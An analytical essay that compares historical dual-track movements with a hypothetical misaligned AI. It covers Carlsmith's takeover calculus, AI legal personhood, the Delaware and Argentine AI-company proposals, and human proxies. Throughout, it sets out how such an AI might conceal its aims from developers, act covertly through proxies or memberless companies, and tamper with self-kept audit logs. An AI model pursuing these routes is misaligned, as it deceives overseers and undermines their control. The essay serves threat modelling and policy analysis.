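# Disanalogies between human dual-track movements and a hedging misaligned AI

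## Dual-track movements and why they are compared with a misaligned AI

A dual-track movement is a political movement that pursues power by lawful and unlawful means at the same time. The lawful track includes elections, court cases, lobbying and contracts, and the unlawful track consists of force, sabotage, intrusion or secret subversion. The Nazi party, the Communist parties of the 1920s and the Irish republicans of the 1980s all worked this way. An older theory of democratisation put violence and elections at opposite ends of a scale and held that a group would give up violence as it took up elections. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's summary, Benedetta Berti's *Armed Political Organizations* rejects this scale as too simple. Berti instead proposes a cyclical model that explains why armed groups set up political wings and enter elections, and how doing so affects later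 decisions about giving up armed struggle.

People who study AI risk worry about misaligned AI, meaning an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. If such a system sought power, it might hedge by keeping several routes to a goal open, so that the failure of one would not end the attempt. A hedging AI is hypothetical and has no record to study, so the obvious place to look is the record of people who tried something similar. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) pairs each of six AI risks with a historical precedent and discusses their similarities and differences. Two of the six risks are sudden and gradual loss of control. Dual-track movements span both categories, since a putsch is sudden and a party grows slowly.

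### Three movements

On 8 and 9 November 1923 Adolf Hitler and his followers tried to seize power in Munich by force. Police fire broke up their march, the authorities banned the Nazi Party, and a court convicted Hitler of treason. He left prison in December 1924 and refounded the party two months later, now planning to win power through elections. The party also had a uniformed paramilitary wing, the SA (Sturmabteilung, roughly "storm detachment"), whose men fought opponents in the streets and at meetings. In September 1930 Hitler swore before the supreme court in Leipzig that his party sought power only by legal means. President Hindenburg lawfully appointed him chancellor on 30 January 1933, but the violence had never stopped. Within weeks the Prussian interior ministry was enrolling SA men as auxiliary police.

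In the Irish case, the armed campaign came before the turn to elections. The Provisional IRA was fighting to end Northern Ireland's place in the United Kingdom. Sinn Féin, the republican party tied to it, had been legal since 1974 but mostly stayed out of elections. *Monitoring the Peace?* (Craig, 2013) describes how the party used its new status during the IRA's 1975 ceasefire to open "incident centres", offices through which it communicated with the government. Sinn Féin turned to elections in 1981, when republican prisoners went on hunger strike and one, Bobby Sands, won a seat in the British parliament from his cell. That October, Danny Morrison, a Sinn Féin organiser, asked the party's annual conference whether anyone would object to taking power with a ballot paper in one hand and an Armalite, the IRA's emblematic rifle, in the other.

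*The IRA and Irish Nationalism*, an official paper in a file of May 1983, records that Sinn Féin then contested an election in Northern Ireland under its own name for the first time since it emerged in 1970, and that its candidates topped the poll in two constituencies. Before that, it had supported candidates who ran under other labels. The IRA kept up its campaign throughout. Some accounts date the end of the strategy to the 1994 ceasefire, and others to 1997.

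The Communist International, or Comintern, the Moscow-led association of Communist parties founded in 1919, wrote the dual track into its rules. At its second congress in 1920, it adopted twenty-one conditions for parties that wanted to join. Lenin drafted the first nineteen, according to Riddell (2022) in *The Comintern’s Twenty-One Conditions, 1920*. The third was based on a forecast that the class struggle in almost every country of Europe and America was entering a phase of civil war, so Communists could not rely on the law to protect them. In the English text credited to the Communist International (1920), parties must therefore create a "parallel illegal apparatus" everywhere to help the party at the decisive moment. Riddell's newer translation from the Russian describes the parallel apparatus as "organisational" rather than "illegal".

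The discrepancy matters for how much secrecy the Comintern demanded of parties in peaceful countries. It matters less for the general design, because both versions required parties to combine legal and illegal activity where emergency laws prevented open work. Both also required the party leadership to control the lawful track. A party had to vet its members of parliament, remove the unreliable ones and subordinate the rest to its leadership, and its newspapers had to obey the same leadership whether or not the party was legal.

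The Nazis turned to elections after force had failed, and the Irish republicans did so after a by-election showed that they could win votes. Only the Comintern prescribed both tracks in advance. It did so for dozens of countries at once, and in most of them the civil war it expected did not happen.

### How armed groups take part in elections

Political scientists have more exact terms for these arrangements. *How and Why Armed Groups Participate in Elections* (2018), by Aila Matanock and Paul Staniland, sorts armed groups' electoral strategies by directness and openness. Staniland's *New working paper with Matanock* defines a strategy as direct if the group runs its own candidates, and open if the group makes official public statements of its electoral position. Combining these distinctions gives four strategies, which exclude groups that ignore elections or attack every party alike.

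| | States its electoral position openly | Conceals it |
|---|---|---|
| **Runs its own candidates** | Overt direct: an openly armed political party | Covert direct: a political wing whose tie to the armed group neither side admits |
| **Runs no candidates** | Overt indirect: open attacks on particular parties or politicians | Covert indirect: secret help for, or harm to, parties the group does not control |

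ThePrint's *How ‘armed gangs’ have tried to influence elections* reports several of the article's examples. In Pakistan, the Muttahida Qaumi Movement, which grew out of an armed student organisation, openly contested elections. The Pakistani Taliban fielded no candidates in the 2013 general election, but publicly warned people to stay away from three parties' rallies and attacked them. In Sri Lanka, the Tamil Tigers quietly supported candidates linked to another Tamil organisation in 1989.

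Matanock and Staniland argue that a group moves from one category to another depending on its power, the popular support it expects, and how far the government tolerates or represses it. According to ThePrint's summary of the argument, groups that expect to do well at the polls run candidates, while those that expect to do badly try to influence parties they do not control. A group that wants to run but is banned may build a formally separate party to avoid the ban.

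The article classes Sinn Féin and the IRA as a covert direct case. Morrison's speech was public, but "covert" here refers to the organisational tie. Groups in this category insist that the party and the armed body are separate and cultivate confusion about the link. Sinn Féin also moved from indirect to direct participation when it began standing its own candidates instead of backing other people's. By the same definitions, the Nazi party belongs under overt direct, because it stood its own candidates and had a uniformed force that marched under the party's flag.

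The Comintern's parties fit the grid less neatly. They stood for parliament, and a further condition obliged them to make their allegiance plain by calling themselves the Communist Party of their country, section of the Communist International. By Matanock and Staniland's two questions, they count as overt direct. But the grid classifies the openness of electoral positions and has no category for a concealed apparatus beneath an open party, which was the subject of the third condition.

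### Where an AI would fall

A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that training has adjusted until a program running on them produces useful output. Operators can load the same weights on many machines at once, and each running instance is a copy. An AI agent is a model set up to act as well as to answer. In his February 2025 essay *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, Carlsmith says a system has "agentic planning" if it can search over plans, choose between them by some criterion and carry them out. He suggests counting each copy as a separate AI, though he suspects this will also lead to some odd results. Copies would have to coordinate to act together, and he does not assume that they would.

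Electoral law reserves candidacy for human beings, so an AI cannot run for office. It would also have a strong reason to conceal any political aims of its own, because developers who discovered them could retrain it or switch it off. The hypothetical AI is therefore closest to the covert indirect category, since it would secretly work through parties, officials or firms that it did not formally control. An AI that secretly ran a whole party through human proxies (people or organisations acting for it, knowingly or not) would be closer to covert direct.

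This category is only the nearest fit for the AI, because Matanock and Staniland wrote about elections and groups that use violence outside the law. An AI's lawful track might consist mostly of paid work, advice and contracts, and have little to do with elections. The AI would also be in the category for a different reason. The Tamil Tigers could in principle have run candidates but judged it better not to, whereas the AI has no such choice.

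However, none of the three famous movements falls in the covert indirect category, which makes the comparison with the AI awkward. The historical record of these movements covers parties that campaigned under their own names, held seats and answered for their conduct in public. The AI's closest historical parallels are covert arrangements, which leave much thinner records. Matanock (2020), in *What Happens When Armed Groups Endorse Politicians?*, explains that researchers identify covert ties from a clear pattern in a group's behaviour, from widespread belief, or from evidence of coordination that surfaces only after the election. Ties that nobody noticed are missing from the record, so the known cases probably overstate how often such arrangements come to light.

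### How many routes to power?

The usual reason to expect an AI to seek power, by one route or several, is instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals will find many of the same means useful. Earlier writers listed resources, information and cognitive enhancement among these means. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) observes that all three are ways of increasing an agent's power to achieve its goals, and that many later researchers have named power itself as a convergent goal.

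If power is useful in almost any form, an AI can hedge rather than rely on one dramatic seizure of it. Carlsmith (2024), in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, lists milder forms of power-seeking to which his analysis also applies, including interfering with shutdown, acquiring resources, manipulating people and supporting another AI's bid for power. An AI could do some of these while doing its assigned job well, and good work earns trust and access. One reader, commenting under the essay, expected that attempts to steer such AIs towards harmless plans would instead produce plans that look benign but shift conditions in the AI's favour, which is close to a small-scale dual-track strategy.

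Carlsmith's framework sets out the conditions under which any of this would be a rational choice. Some concern what kind of system the AI is. It must make plans that drive its behaviour and stay consistent long enough for it to carry them out, and it must care about outcomes far enough ahead that it has time to take power and use it. He thinks developers are already aiming for most of these properties, because a system needs them to run a company or a week-long coding project. The remaining conditions concern incentives, where the AI weighs its best plan for takeover against its best alternative.

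Carlsmith's 2025 essay gives the example of an employee who considers hacking her company's payment system. She thinks her chances of success are about even. If she succeeds, she gets ten million dollars and a life on the run. She would have to lie and steal, which she may dislike for its own sake, and if she fails, the police may catch her. Alternatively, she could keep doing her job. Carlsmith calls the corresponding attitudes ambition (how much the agent values the prize), inhibition (how much it dislikes what it must do to get it), failure aversion (how much it dislikes trying and failing) and satisfaction with the alternative.

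He reasons in rough expected-value terms and warns that the parts may not combine simply. In the simplest form, the takeover plan wins when

p × (A − I) + (1 − p) × F > S

where p is the probability of success, A the value of the prize, I the cost of the inhibitions on the way, F the value of the world after a failed attempt, and S the value of the best alternative.

The classic case for AI risk, which Carlsmith associates with Nick Bostrom's 2014 work and with Eliezer Yudkowsky, leaves out most of these terms. It assumes an AI so capable that it could take over by a very wide variety of methods and would be nearly certain to succeed. If success is nearly certain, p is close to 1 and the failure term drops out. If there are very many methods, the AI can pick one that violates none of its inhibitions, so I shrinks towards zero. The condition then reduces to A > S, which means the AI only has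 to see some advantage in having taken over. For example, an AI that wanted a single paperclip might take over the world so that it could keep checking that it had made one.

When the AI has no easy routes to takeover, its chance of success and its inhibitions matter again. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a successful takeover is worth 10 to the AI, the alternative 9 and failure 0. Without inhibitions, the AI needs a better than 90 per cent chance of success before trying makes sense. If the only route that works involves deception, and training has given the AI an aversion to deception worth 2, then success is worth 8, less than the alternative, and no probability is high enough. Carlsmith makes the same point about the paperclip, where even a one per cent chance that the attempt gets it destroyed makes takeover look less appealing. Where there are few routes, developers can also hope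 to close them one at a time, by securing whatever the AI would have to attack or by training it against the conduct a route requires.

Much depends on S. One commenter on the 2024 essay raised the serious objection that a misaligned AI would value its best benign alternative at close to zero, because its values would hardly overlap with ours. If S is 1 in the example and the inhibition stays at 2, any chance of success above one in eight is enough. On that view, having fewer routes would make an AI less likely to succeed but would do little to make it hold back.

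Another commenter argued almost the reverse. Violent takeover takes a lot of resources and is risky, and others, including other AIs, would resist it, so the commenter thought an AI might do better to seek the right to own its labour and grow rich by selling its services. That raises S by adding lawful power to it. Someone replied that lawful and peaceful does not mean voluntary, and gave the example of AIs bribing politicians to legalise something ruinous.

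The exchange shows that Carlsmith's framework doesn't fully capture hedging. Carlsmith deliberately simplifies the decision to a choice between the best rogue option and the best non-rogue option. A dual-track actor puts off that choice for as long as it can, and its lawful work is both an alternative to the unlawful plan and preparation for it. How much the second track adds to the chance of success depends on whether discovery of one track also ends the other.

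Carlsmith's distinction helps show which AIs the movements resemble. None of the movements had an easy route to power. Hitler tried force first and was in prison within the week, and Morrison said in the same speech that he did not expect to win by the ballot box alone. An AI that could take over by almost any method would have no use for their strategy. The comparison is most informative for AIs in a middle range, which have some real chance of success by some routes and a great deal to lose. Carlsmith thinks these weaker systems matter because their labour could help make later ones safe. In the later essay, he finds it "disturbingly plausible" that after very rapid progress the first superintelligent agent would have easy routes to power, but he adds that it would arrive in a world already full of somewhat weaker AIs, some of them working to restrain it.

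### How to test the analogy

An argument by analogy reasons that if two things are alike in known respects and one has a further feature, the other probably has it too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) explains a set of terms for analyzing such arguments, which John Maynard Keynes introduced in 1921 and Mary Hesse developed in the 1960s. The positive analogy is the known similarities, the negative analogy is the known differences, and the neutral analogy is the features of the familiar case that the new one may or may not share.

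Dual-track movements and a hedging AI both pursue an aim that the authorities would stop if they could, and both can benefit from lawful means and from concealment. Among other differences, an AI is not a citizen and can run as many copies at once. It is unclear whether an AI would hold to one aim for years, as the movements' leaders did.

Counting similarities and differences does not settle whether an analogy is good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Peter Achinstein's example of swans and line segments. "Has the same colour as", among swans, behaves logically just like "is congruent with" among line segments. Swans of the same colour are often found in groups, but it would be absurd to conclude that congruent line segments are too, because the logical likeness has no bearing on grouping. Nobody has yet produced an acceptable general rule for telling good analogies from bad.

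Hesse's answer was that, in the familiar case, the shared features must be causally connected with the feature that the argument carries over, and no essential part of that causal connection may be among the known differences. Critics find this requirement too strict. Benjamin Franklin correctly inferred that pointed metal rods would attract lightning from a long list of properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, without knowing the mechanism. But Franklin could test his inference by experiment. Nobody can stage an AI takeover to test a lesson from Weimar Germany, which is a good reason to hold the historical analogy to the stricter standard and treat a past case as a guide only where the factor that produced its outcome is also present in the new one.

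Hitler's putsch of 1923 shows how the test works. He survived the failed putsch and returned by lawful means because a court gave him a short sentence, the prison released him early and the law allowed him to found his party again. A misaligned AI caught in a comparable attempt has no right to any of this treatment. So even though the two attempts may be closely alike, the putsch is not evidence that the AI could also survive a failed attempt at force and return by lawful means.

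A difference between the movements and the AI does not necessarily put the AI at a disadvantage. It may remove something the movements relied on, something that held them back, or both. For example, an AI cannot register a political party, so it cannot win seats or the protection they bring, but it also has no party office for the police to search.

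## Legal standing: what a lawful party has and an AI lacks

Legal standing, in a broad sense, is a recognised place in law and politics. It starts with legal personhood, the capacity to hold legal rights and duties, which lets its holder own property, make contracts and sue. It also includes political rights and due process. The dual-track movements kept most of this standing even while some of their members were breaking the law, and they used it heavily.

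### What standing gave the movements

Twelve Nazis entered the Reichstag, the German parliament, in May 1928. One was Joseph Goebbels, the party's leader in Berlin, who was facing several prosecutions. Under the Weimar constitution, the authorities could not prosecute or arrest a deputy without the Reichstag's consent unless they caught him in the act. The Reichstag could lift this immunity by a vote, so Goebbels's protection depended on the other parties. Deputies also received an allowance and free rail travel. Shortly after the election, Goebbels mocked these privileges in his newspaper, calling himself a holder of immunity and of a free rail pass.

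A seat was useful to Irish republicans too. In December 1982 the British government used anti-terrorism law to bar Gerry Adams, then vice-president of Sinn Féin, from entering Great Britain. It lifted the order in June 1983, after West Belfast had elected him to parliament. Parliament had earlier responded to Bobby Sands winning a seat from prison by disqualifying anyone serving a sentence of more than a year. Sands had died on hunger strike, so the republicans nominated his election agent, Owen Carron, who was not a prisoner, and Carron won. The new law did little to hinder the movement because it had plenty of other eligible candidates.

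The movements owned property, which gave them a base. The Nazi party collected dues, ran a publishing house and a daily newspaper, and in 1930 bought a mansion in Munich as its headquarters. The movements could also go to court. During the Irish general election of February 1982, the government used a broadcasting law to keep Sinn Féin off the air. Seán Lynch, one of the party's candidates, challenged the order, and the High Court found the law unconstitutional. Sinn Féin lost when the Supreme Court reversed that decision, but the case had forced ministers to defend the ban in court.

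Hitler gained most from being a defendant. At his trial in Munich in February and March 1924, the judges let him speak for hours, question witnesses and present the putsch as a patriotic duty, while newspapers across Germany reported what he said. They sentenced him to five years, with the prospect of early release. The law required courts to deport foreigners convicted of treason, and Hitler was still an Austrian citizen, but the court declined to deport him because, in its view, he thought and felt as a German.

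For years, Hitler lacked some of the rights that an AI lacks. He gave up his Austrian citizenship in 1925 and was stateless until February 1932, when Nazi officials in the state of Brunswick gave him a government post that made him a German citizen in time to run for president. For those seven years, the party's leader could neither vote nor stand for election. This hardly held him back, because he could still own property, sign contracts, publish and appear in court, and his followers could sit in parliament for him. The movement depended much more on his ordinary legal personhood than on his having political rights.

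Hitler used a courtroom again on 25 September 1930, eleven days after his party came second in a national election. Three young officers were on trial in Leipzig for spreading Nazi propaganda in the army, and the defence called him as a witness. He swore that the party would keep to legal means, but he also told the judges that once it had won, it would set up its own court and heads would roll. The oath gave generals and conservative politicians a public assurance they could point to, while his followers could tell from the threat that the aim had not changed. He could do both because the court accepted him as a person able to take an oath.

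### The same list for an AI

An AI has none of this. *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (Alexander and Caviola, 2026) explains that AI systems are not legal persons under current US law. It is also unsettled whether the law should treat an AI as a product, a service, a platform or something else.

An AI cannot vote or stand for office. The Tennessee House GOP's *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) cites candidates in Wyoming and abroad who tried to run AI systems for public office. The Wyoming candidate was a man, Victor Miller, who ran for mayor of Cheyenne in 2024 and promised to let a chatbot make the decisions. If he had won, he would have held the office and its legal protections, not the chatbot.

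An AI cannot own anything, so whatever it earns belongs to someone else. It cannot sue, and because nobody can put it on trial, it cannot use a trial to state its case. Its developer can investigate it in private and switch it off without a hearing.

The law instead deals with the person or company behind the AI. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, introduced in the 2025–2026 session, would write this into statute. It would attribute all assets that an AI system generates or manages to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating it. The owner or user who directed the AI would be responsible for any harm, and developers would be liable for defects. Any attempt to hold the AI itself liable would be void.

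Lacking legal standing mostly makes the lawful track less valuable to a hedging AI. An AI that hoped to get rich by selling its services, as one of Carlsmith's commenters suggested, could not keep the proceeds. In Carlsmith's framework, this lowers the value of the AI's best alternative to a takeover. Some scholars therefore want to give AIs property and contract rights as a way to keep the peace.

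An AI's lack of legal standing also leaves the state with fewer of its usual targets. When the authorities banned the Nazi party in 1923, they could also seize its property and prosecute its leaders. A misaligned AI has no membership list or bank account, and its owner would pay any fine. The advantage to the AI is limited, because an owner who pays for the damage has good reason to watch the AI closely and has far more control over it than any Weimar ministry had over the Nazis.

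### State laws against AI personhood

Several American states have ruled out AI personhood by statute. Alexander and Caviola count bills in twelve states since 2022 and four enacted laws: Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023, Utah in 2024 and Tennessee in 2026. Idaho's House Bill 720 denied personhood to environmental entities, inanimate objects, animals and AI systems, but legislators at the time were more worried about rights for rivers than about AI.

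The Regulatory Review's 2026 *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* lists Tennessee's bill as pending, but the legislative record shows that the measure became law. According to FastDemocracy, a bill tracker, the House substituted the Senate's companion bill for its own on 8 April 2026, and the companion became Public Chapter 781 on 28 April. The law firm Orrick gives 23 April as the date it took effect.

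The law is narrower than some descriptions suggest. Its sponsors wanted to exclude AI from the terms "life", "natural person" and "person", but FastDemocracy's description of the law as enacted mentions only "person". In the Tennessee Code, that term no longer covers artificial intelligence, algorithms, software, computer hardware or any type of machine. As introduced, the Tennessee General Assembly's *An Act to amend Tennessee Code Annotated, Title 1* put this exclusion directly beside a clause stating that "person" includes a corporation, firm, company or association.

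These laws change little at present, because AI systems already had no rights. Alexander and Caviola think the laws' main effect is to stop judges from recognising AI personhood, which courts might otherwise have done under the common law. The Nonhuman Rights Project, a group that litigates for animals, has challenged Utah's law, arguing that it violates the separation of powers. The Regulatory Review describes the case as pending.

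None of the bans has an expiry date, according to The Regulatory Review, and repealing one may be politically awkward. But Alexander and Caviola point out that the bans do not address whether a non-person may run a corporation. A state can refuse to treat an AI as a person and still treat a company as one, even if an AI makes all the company's decisions. Ohio's bill would close this gap by barring AI systems from serving as an officer, director or manager of any legal entity, but it is not among the four that have become law.

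In May 2026, a vendor claimed that an AI agent had formed a company in Ohio. The claim rests on the vendor's word. Even if it is true, it shows little about personhood, because filing formation papers is a clerical step that does not make the filer the owner.

### A company without members

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued in a series of articles beginning in 2014 that company law already gives software a way to acquire most of the practical powers of a person. He built the argument on the limited liability company, or LLC, an American form of business whose owners, called members, do not answer personally for its debts. An LLC is a legal person and can own property, make contracts and sue. Its members run it under an operating agreement, a private contract that the law lets them write largely as they like. The argument then has four steps:

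1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement under which the company acts as a particular piece of software determines. The software needs no legal status for this, because a contract can make an obligation depend on almost any event, including the output of a program.
3. She transfers money to the company, along with ownership of the software.
4. She withdraws from the company and names no successor.

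If someone leaves behind a company that owns a piece of software and follows its output, the law still does not regard the software as a person. But the company can rent computers, hire lawyers and hold money, and no human has the right to overrule it from within.

The fourth step is the most open to attack. Many states have based their LLC laws on a model statute, the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, under which a company dissolves after ninety consecutive days without members. Bayern reads this rule as a default that the operating agreement can override because, he notes, the Act does not list it among the provisions that an agreement may not change.

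The text of the same Act supports a good reply to this. It defines an operating agreement as an agreement of the members, so once the last member has gone, it is unclear whose agreement would keep the company in existence. A judge might also doubt that a legislature meant to create ownerless companies by leaving one item off a list. State laws also differ. Delaware's existing LLC statute dissolves a company that has lost its last member unless a successor joins, normally within ninety days.

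A variant of the scheme avoids the problem of missing members by having two companies own each other. Each then has a member on paper, though no human owns either. A court could disregard this arrangement, and a legislature could forbid it. Even if neither did, a bank would usually want the name of a human who controls the company before opening an account.

Bayern's argument has nevertheless influenced the debate. According to The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity*, a 2023 article in *Science* argued that existing law in several states does not clearly stop an AI from running a company. John Nay, who co-wrote the article, founded Norm Ai, a company that encodes law and regulation into AI systems and is now the private partner in Delaware's attempt to legislate on the subject.

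A memberless company would be the most useful legal form under discussion for a misaligned AI, because no owner could inspect the accounts or replace the software. The AI would first need a human founder willing to hand over the money and withdraw, and then courts willing to accept the result. No court appears to have ruled on such a company.

### Delaware's draft AI company

Delaware is the leading American state for incorporation and was home to 68 per cent of the Fortune 500 in 2022, according to Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026). In July, Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, and John Nay announced in Fortune (2026) a new form of company, the "artificial intelligence company" (AIC), a legal entity managed by an AI agent. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft bill dated 2 June, would create it.

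Under the draft, every AIC must have exactly one member. The member can be a human or one of four kinds of Delaware business entity, but not another AIC, so AI companies could not own one another in a chain. An AIC that loses its member dissolves. The bill would therefore let an AI run a company, but not a company without a member, which Bayern thought was possible.

The AI agent, called the manager, runs the company. It can bind the company to contracts and may decide to pay out profits, but only the member can receive those profits. It must keep a signed record of each of its actions. The member can read every record, retrain or alter the agent, change the company's stated purpose and dissolve the company at any time.

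Descriptions of the proposal differ on who controls litigation. In Fortune, Patibanda-Sanchez and Nay write that the AIC can sue and be sued "at the agent's direction". Under the draft, the company can sue in its own name, but only the member may start and maintain an action to enforce its rights. Under that rule, an AI manager would have much less access to the courts than Sinn Féin's candidate had in 1982.

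Owning the AIC does not by itself make the member liable for the company's debts. The member loses that protection if it leaves the company short of capital, uses it for fraud or a wilful violation of law, or lets it do business that the member knows, or should know, falls outside its stated purpose. Ohio's bill, although hostile to AI companies, also treats deliberate undercapitalisation as a reason to hold those behind a company liable.

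Company law often depends on what someone knew or intended, which is awkward when no human made the decision. Under the draft, the law would presume that the agent and the AIC know any fact that the agent holds or can derive from its structure, abilities and training. It would also presume that the agent intended the consequences a prudent human would have foreseen. Fasken is unsure how these presumptions would work in practice. The first could be very broad, because a large language model can derive so much from its training.

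AICs would at first operate only in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which the state can waive particular rules. A committee with ten voting members, including the secretary of state, the attorney general and the chief justice, would decide which applicants to admit. Applicants must be Delaware entities, so no individual human could be the direct member of an AIC during the trial. Applicants must also swear that they can terminate the AI agent.

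An AIC in the sandbox could trade only with other organisations, because the draft allows tests only with a "counterparty" and defines that term to exclude individuals. It would have to tell each counterparty that the test is temporary and who is behind it. Banking would be prohibited. Each test could last at most 24 months, the sandbox would close after 30 months, and the act would expire 36 months after enactment unless the legislature extended it.

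The legislature has not yet considered the draft. WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’* reports that lawmakers are expected to take it up when they return in January 2027. Because the bill imposes a tax and fees, it needs the votes of three-fifths of the members elected to each house.

The idea has already met objections. David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, called it "a solution in search of a problem" and worried about outsourcing liability. Christopher Bruner of the University of Georgia told WHYY that there was no overarching plan for the fallout from AI-run companies, and that too little was known about whom the state would admit. State senator Stephanie Hansen pointed to recent incidents in which AI agents escaped their testing environments, including the July attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

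In reply to the liability objection, Patibanda-Sanchez said the state was trying to define where liability falls, not to shield anyone from it. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the state's sandbox subcommittee, responded to the point about escapes by saying that those agents escaped from technical sandboxes, which are sealed computing environments, whereas Delaware is proposing a legal one. He compared the two to a firewall and a fire code. The distinction is correct, but it does not fully answer Hansen's concern. The legal sandbox depends on logs that the AI manager keeps of its own conduct, and Fasken notes reports of agents manipulating records and audit logs. If a manager can alter its log, supervisors may be reading an account it has tailored for them.

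Governor Matt Meyer argues that AI-run business is coming anyway and that a confined trial is better than ignoring it. The state has a financial motive too. Fasken reports that incorporation fees and taxes bring in more than two billion dollars, about a third of Delaware's revenue, and that Texas and Nevada are competing for the business. The draft sets an annual tax of $1,000 on each AIC. This competition makes AI's present lack of legal standing less secure than the personhood bans suggest, because one state willing to register AI companies could create them for customers across the country.

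Delaware's version would give a hedging AI routine authority over contracts and payments, and a lawful reason to make commercial decisions without a human approving each one. It would not make the AI independent, since the member could close the company at any time. The company would also be a poor cover for anything secret, because it would have to carry "AIC" or an equivalent in its name and disclose its status to everyone it dealt with.

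### Argentina's "non-human corporation"

Argentina's president, Javier Milei, proposed a looser arrangement in a *Financial Times* op-ed on 4 June 2026, with contributions from his deregulation minister, Federico Sturzenegger. According to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss*, the proposal centres on the "non-human corporation", an entity run by AI agents or robots that may have human shareholders but does not need them. A company without shareholders would resemble Bayern's memberless company, except that the legislature would have created it on purpose.

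It would also depart sharply from existing Argentine law, which has no concept of a company without persons, as El Cronista's *Empresas sin humanos en Argentina* explains. Even where one company owns another, humans must represent it. QOSHE's *Milei looks to lay the foundations to create 'non-human companies'* (2026) reported on 9 June that a bill sponsored by Sturzenegger had recently gone to Congress, and described the new companies as managed exclusively by AI. This suggests a company with no human administrator, but an op-ed and a newspaper column cannot establish what the statute would require, which depends on the wording of the bill's clauses on administration. A law could let an AI make every business decision and still require a human to sign filings or receive a summons.

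The historian Yuval Noah Harari replied in the same newspaper. La Nación's *Yuval Harari cuestionó a Milei por su iniciativa* (2026) reports that he argued legal personhood is a general-purpose key that would also let AIs into financial, economic and political systems. According to Ratopati's *AI Legal Personhood*, he expected AI-run companies to own property, hire workers, sue people and make political donations. The Buenos Aires Times (2026) quotes his warning that a country granting personhood to AIs could become "not a company-state, but an AI-state", where non-human corporations might govern the inhabitants.

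Accountability was among Harari's main concerns. He argued that courts cannot jail an AI as they can a human executive, so an AI might take risks and exploit loopholes that a human would be deterred from. According to the Buenos Aires Herald's *Milei, Harari clash over ‘non-human companies’ as Argentina pushes AI legal framework*, he feared organisations with great economic and political influence but no human decision-maker directly responsible for their actions.

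Milei (2026), in *Legal personhood for AI companies*, answered that personhood makes a company easier to hold to account because it ties assets to an activity, and anyone the company cheats can claim against those assets. He argued that if AI-run firms are riskier than human-run ones, the case for giving them legal personality is stronger. He added that humans exploit loopholes too, and that nobody proposed abolishing corporations after Enron collapsed.

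Milei also thought Harari had contradicted himself by saying that an AI has no reason to fear punishment, but that it would do everything to avoid bankruptcy, which would be like death to it. If an AI fears death, Milei reasoned, it has more at stake than an executive who fears prison, and should be more careful to stay within the law.

The contradiction is weaker than he suggests. An AI that dreads bankruptcy has a reason to obey the law when obeying keeps the company solvent, but once the company is failing, the same dread gives it a reason to hide losses or gamble. The comparison with death is also doubtful, because if a court dissolves the company, the model's weights still exist and its copies can keep running elsewhere. Liquidation would deter an AI only if it cared about that company or needed the company's money for its goals. That may be true of an AI whose task is to make the business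 succeed, but there is less reason to expect it of a misaligned AI for which the company is only one of several routes to power.

Milei made the stronger argument about Harari's historical comparison, the Dutch East India Company, which ruled territory in Asia. He replied that the company could do so because the Dutch state had given it sovereign powers, including the right to use military force and conclude treaties. A company that a court can dissolve and whose assets creditors can seize is much weaker. His reply shifts the question from whether an AI company should be a legal person to which powers the state attaches to that status.

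### Commercial and political standing

AIs may well gain commercial standing. Proposals in Delaware and Argentina would let a company run by an AI own property, make contracts and sue, and other jurisdictions would have a financial reason to follow them. None of these proposals appears to grant political standing, meaning a vote, the right to stand for office, a seat or the immunity that comes with one.

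Political rights for AIs would also raise a problem that commercial rights do not. Alexander and Caviola warn that because AI systems are easy to copy, one firm might produce a huge number of new voters by itself. An election would no longer be a count of separate people if one participant could multiply at will. Even a legislature quite friendly to AI companies would therefore have a strong reason to stop short of giving AIs the vote.

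The two kinds of standing overlap because companies spend money on politics. Since a 2010 Supreme Court decision, American corporations have been free to spend independently on elections, and they also lobby and fund campaigns on public questions. Delaware's draft would let an AIC pursue any lawful purpose except banking, whether for profit or not. The sandbox would limit early AICs to approved tests, but a permanent version without those limits might let an AI direct a political budget. Harari's worry about donations is therefore better founded than his vision of an AI-state.

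Even so, Goebbels got his immunity and Adams got into Great Britain because voters elected them. A budget would not have secured either. An AI that wanted the same protection for its lawful track would need a person to hold the seat, and the immunity would cover that person, not the AI.

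## Human proxies: acting through people who may refuse, err or inform

An AI lacks legal standing, so it would have to rely on people for most of its lawful track. It would also need them for any physical task on either track, at least until capable robots are common. These human proxies would have their own aims, and any of them could refuse, make mistakes or go to the police.

Economists call this a principal–agent problem, in which one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) whose aims and knowledge differ from its own. A landlord who pays a builder by the day wants the roof finished, but the builder may prefer a longer job, and only the builder knows whether the beams need replacing. Writers on AI safety usually treat the developer as the principal and the AI as the agent. When an AI works through people, it becomes the principal and faces the same problem as its developer.

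### Control and exposure in covert groups

A lawful firm can manage its staff with written instructions, accounts, inspections and lawsuits, but a covert group cannot sue, and prosecutors can use its records to convict its members. Shapiro (2008), in *Bureaucracy and Control in Terrorist Organizations*, argues that such groups therefore face a trade-off between security and control. Leaders control members through messages, reports and punishments, all of which make the authorities more likely to find the group.

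Leaders would need less control if members fully shared their goals and knowledge. Shapiro gives three reasons why this rarely happens. First, people who are good at violence tend to want more of it than is politically useful. The IRA repeatedly had trouble with combat units that pushed for attacks when the organisation wanted to limit them. Second, members underground don't receive the same information as their leaders. Third, isolation changes how members interpret what they hear, and some eventually value action for its own sake. A former bomb-maker for the Ulster Volunteer Force, a Protestant paramilitary group, told Shapiro that its leaders had not punished some heinous and counterproductive acts because they needed to keep their members' support.

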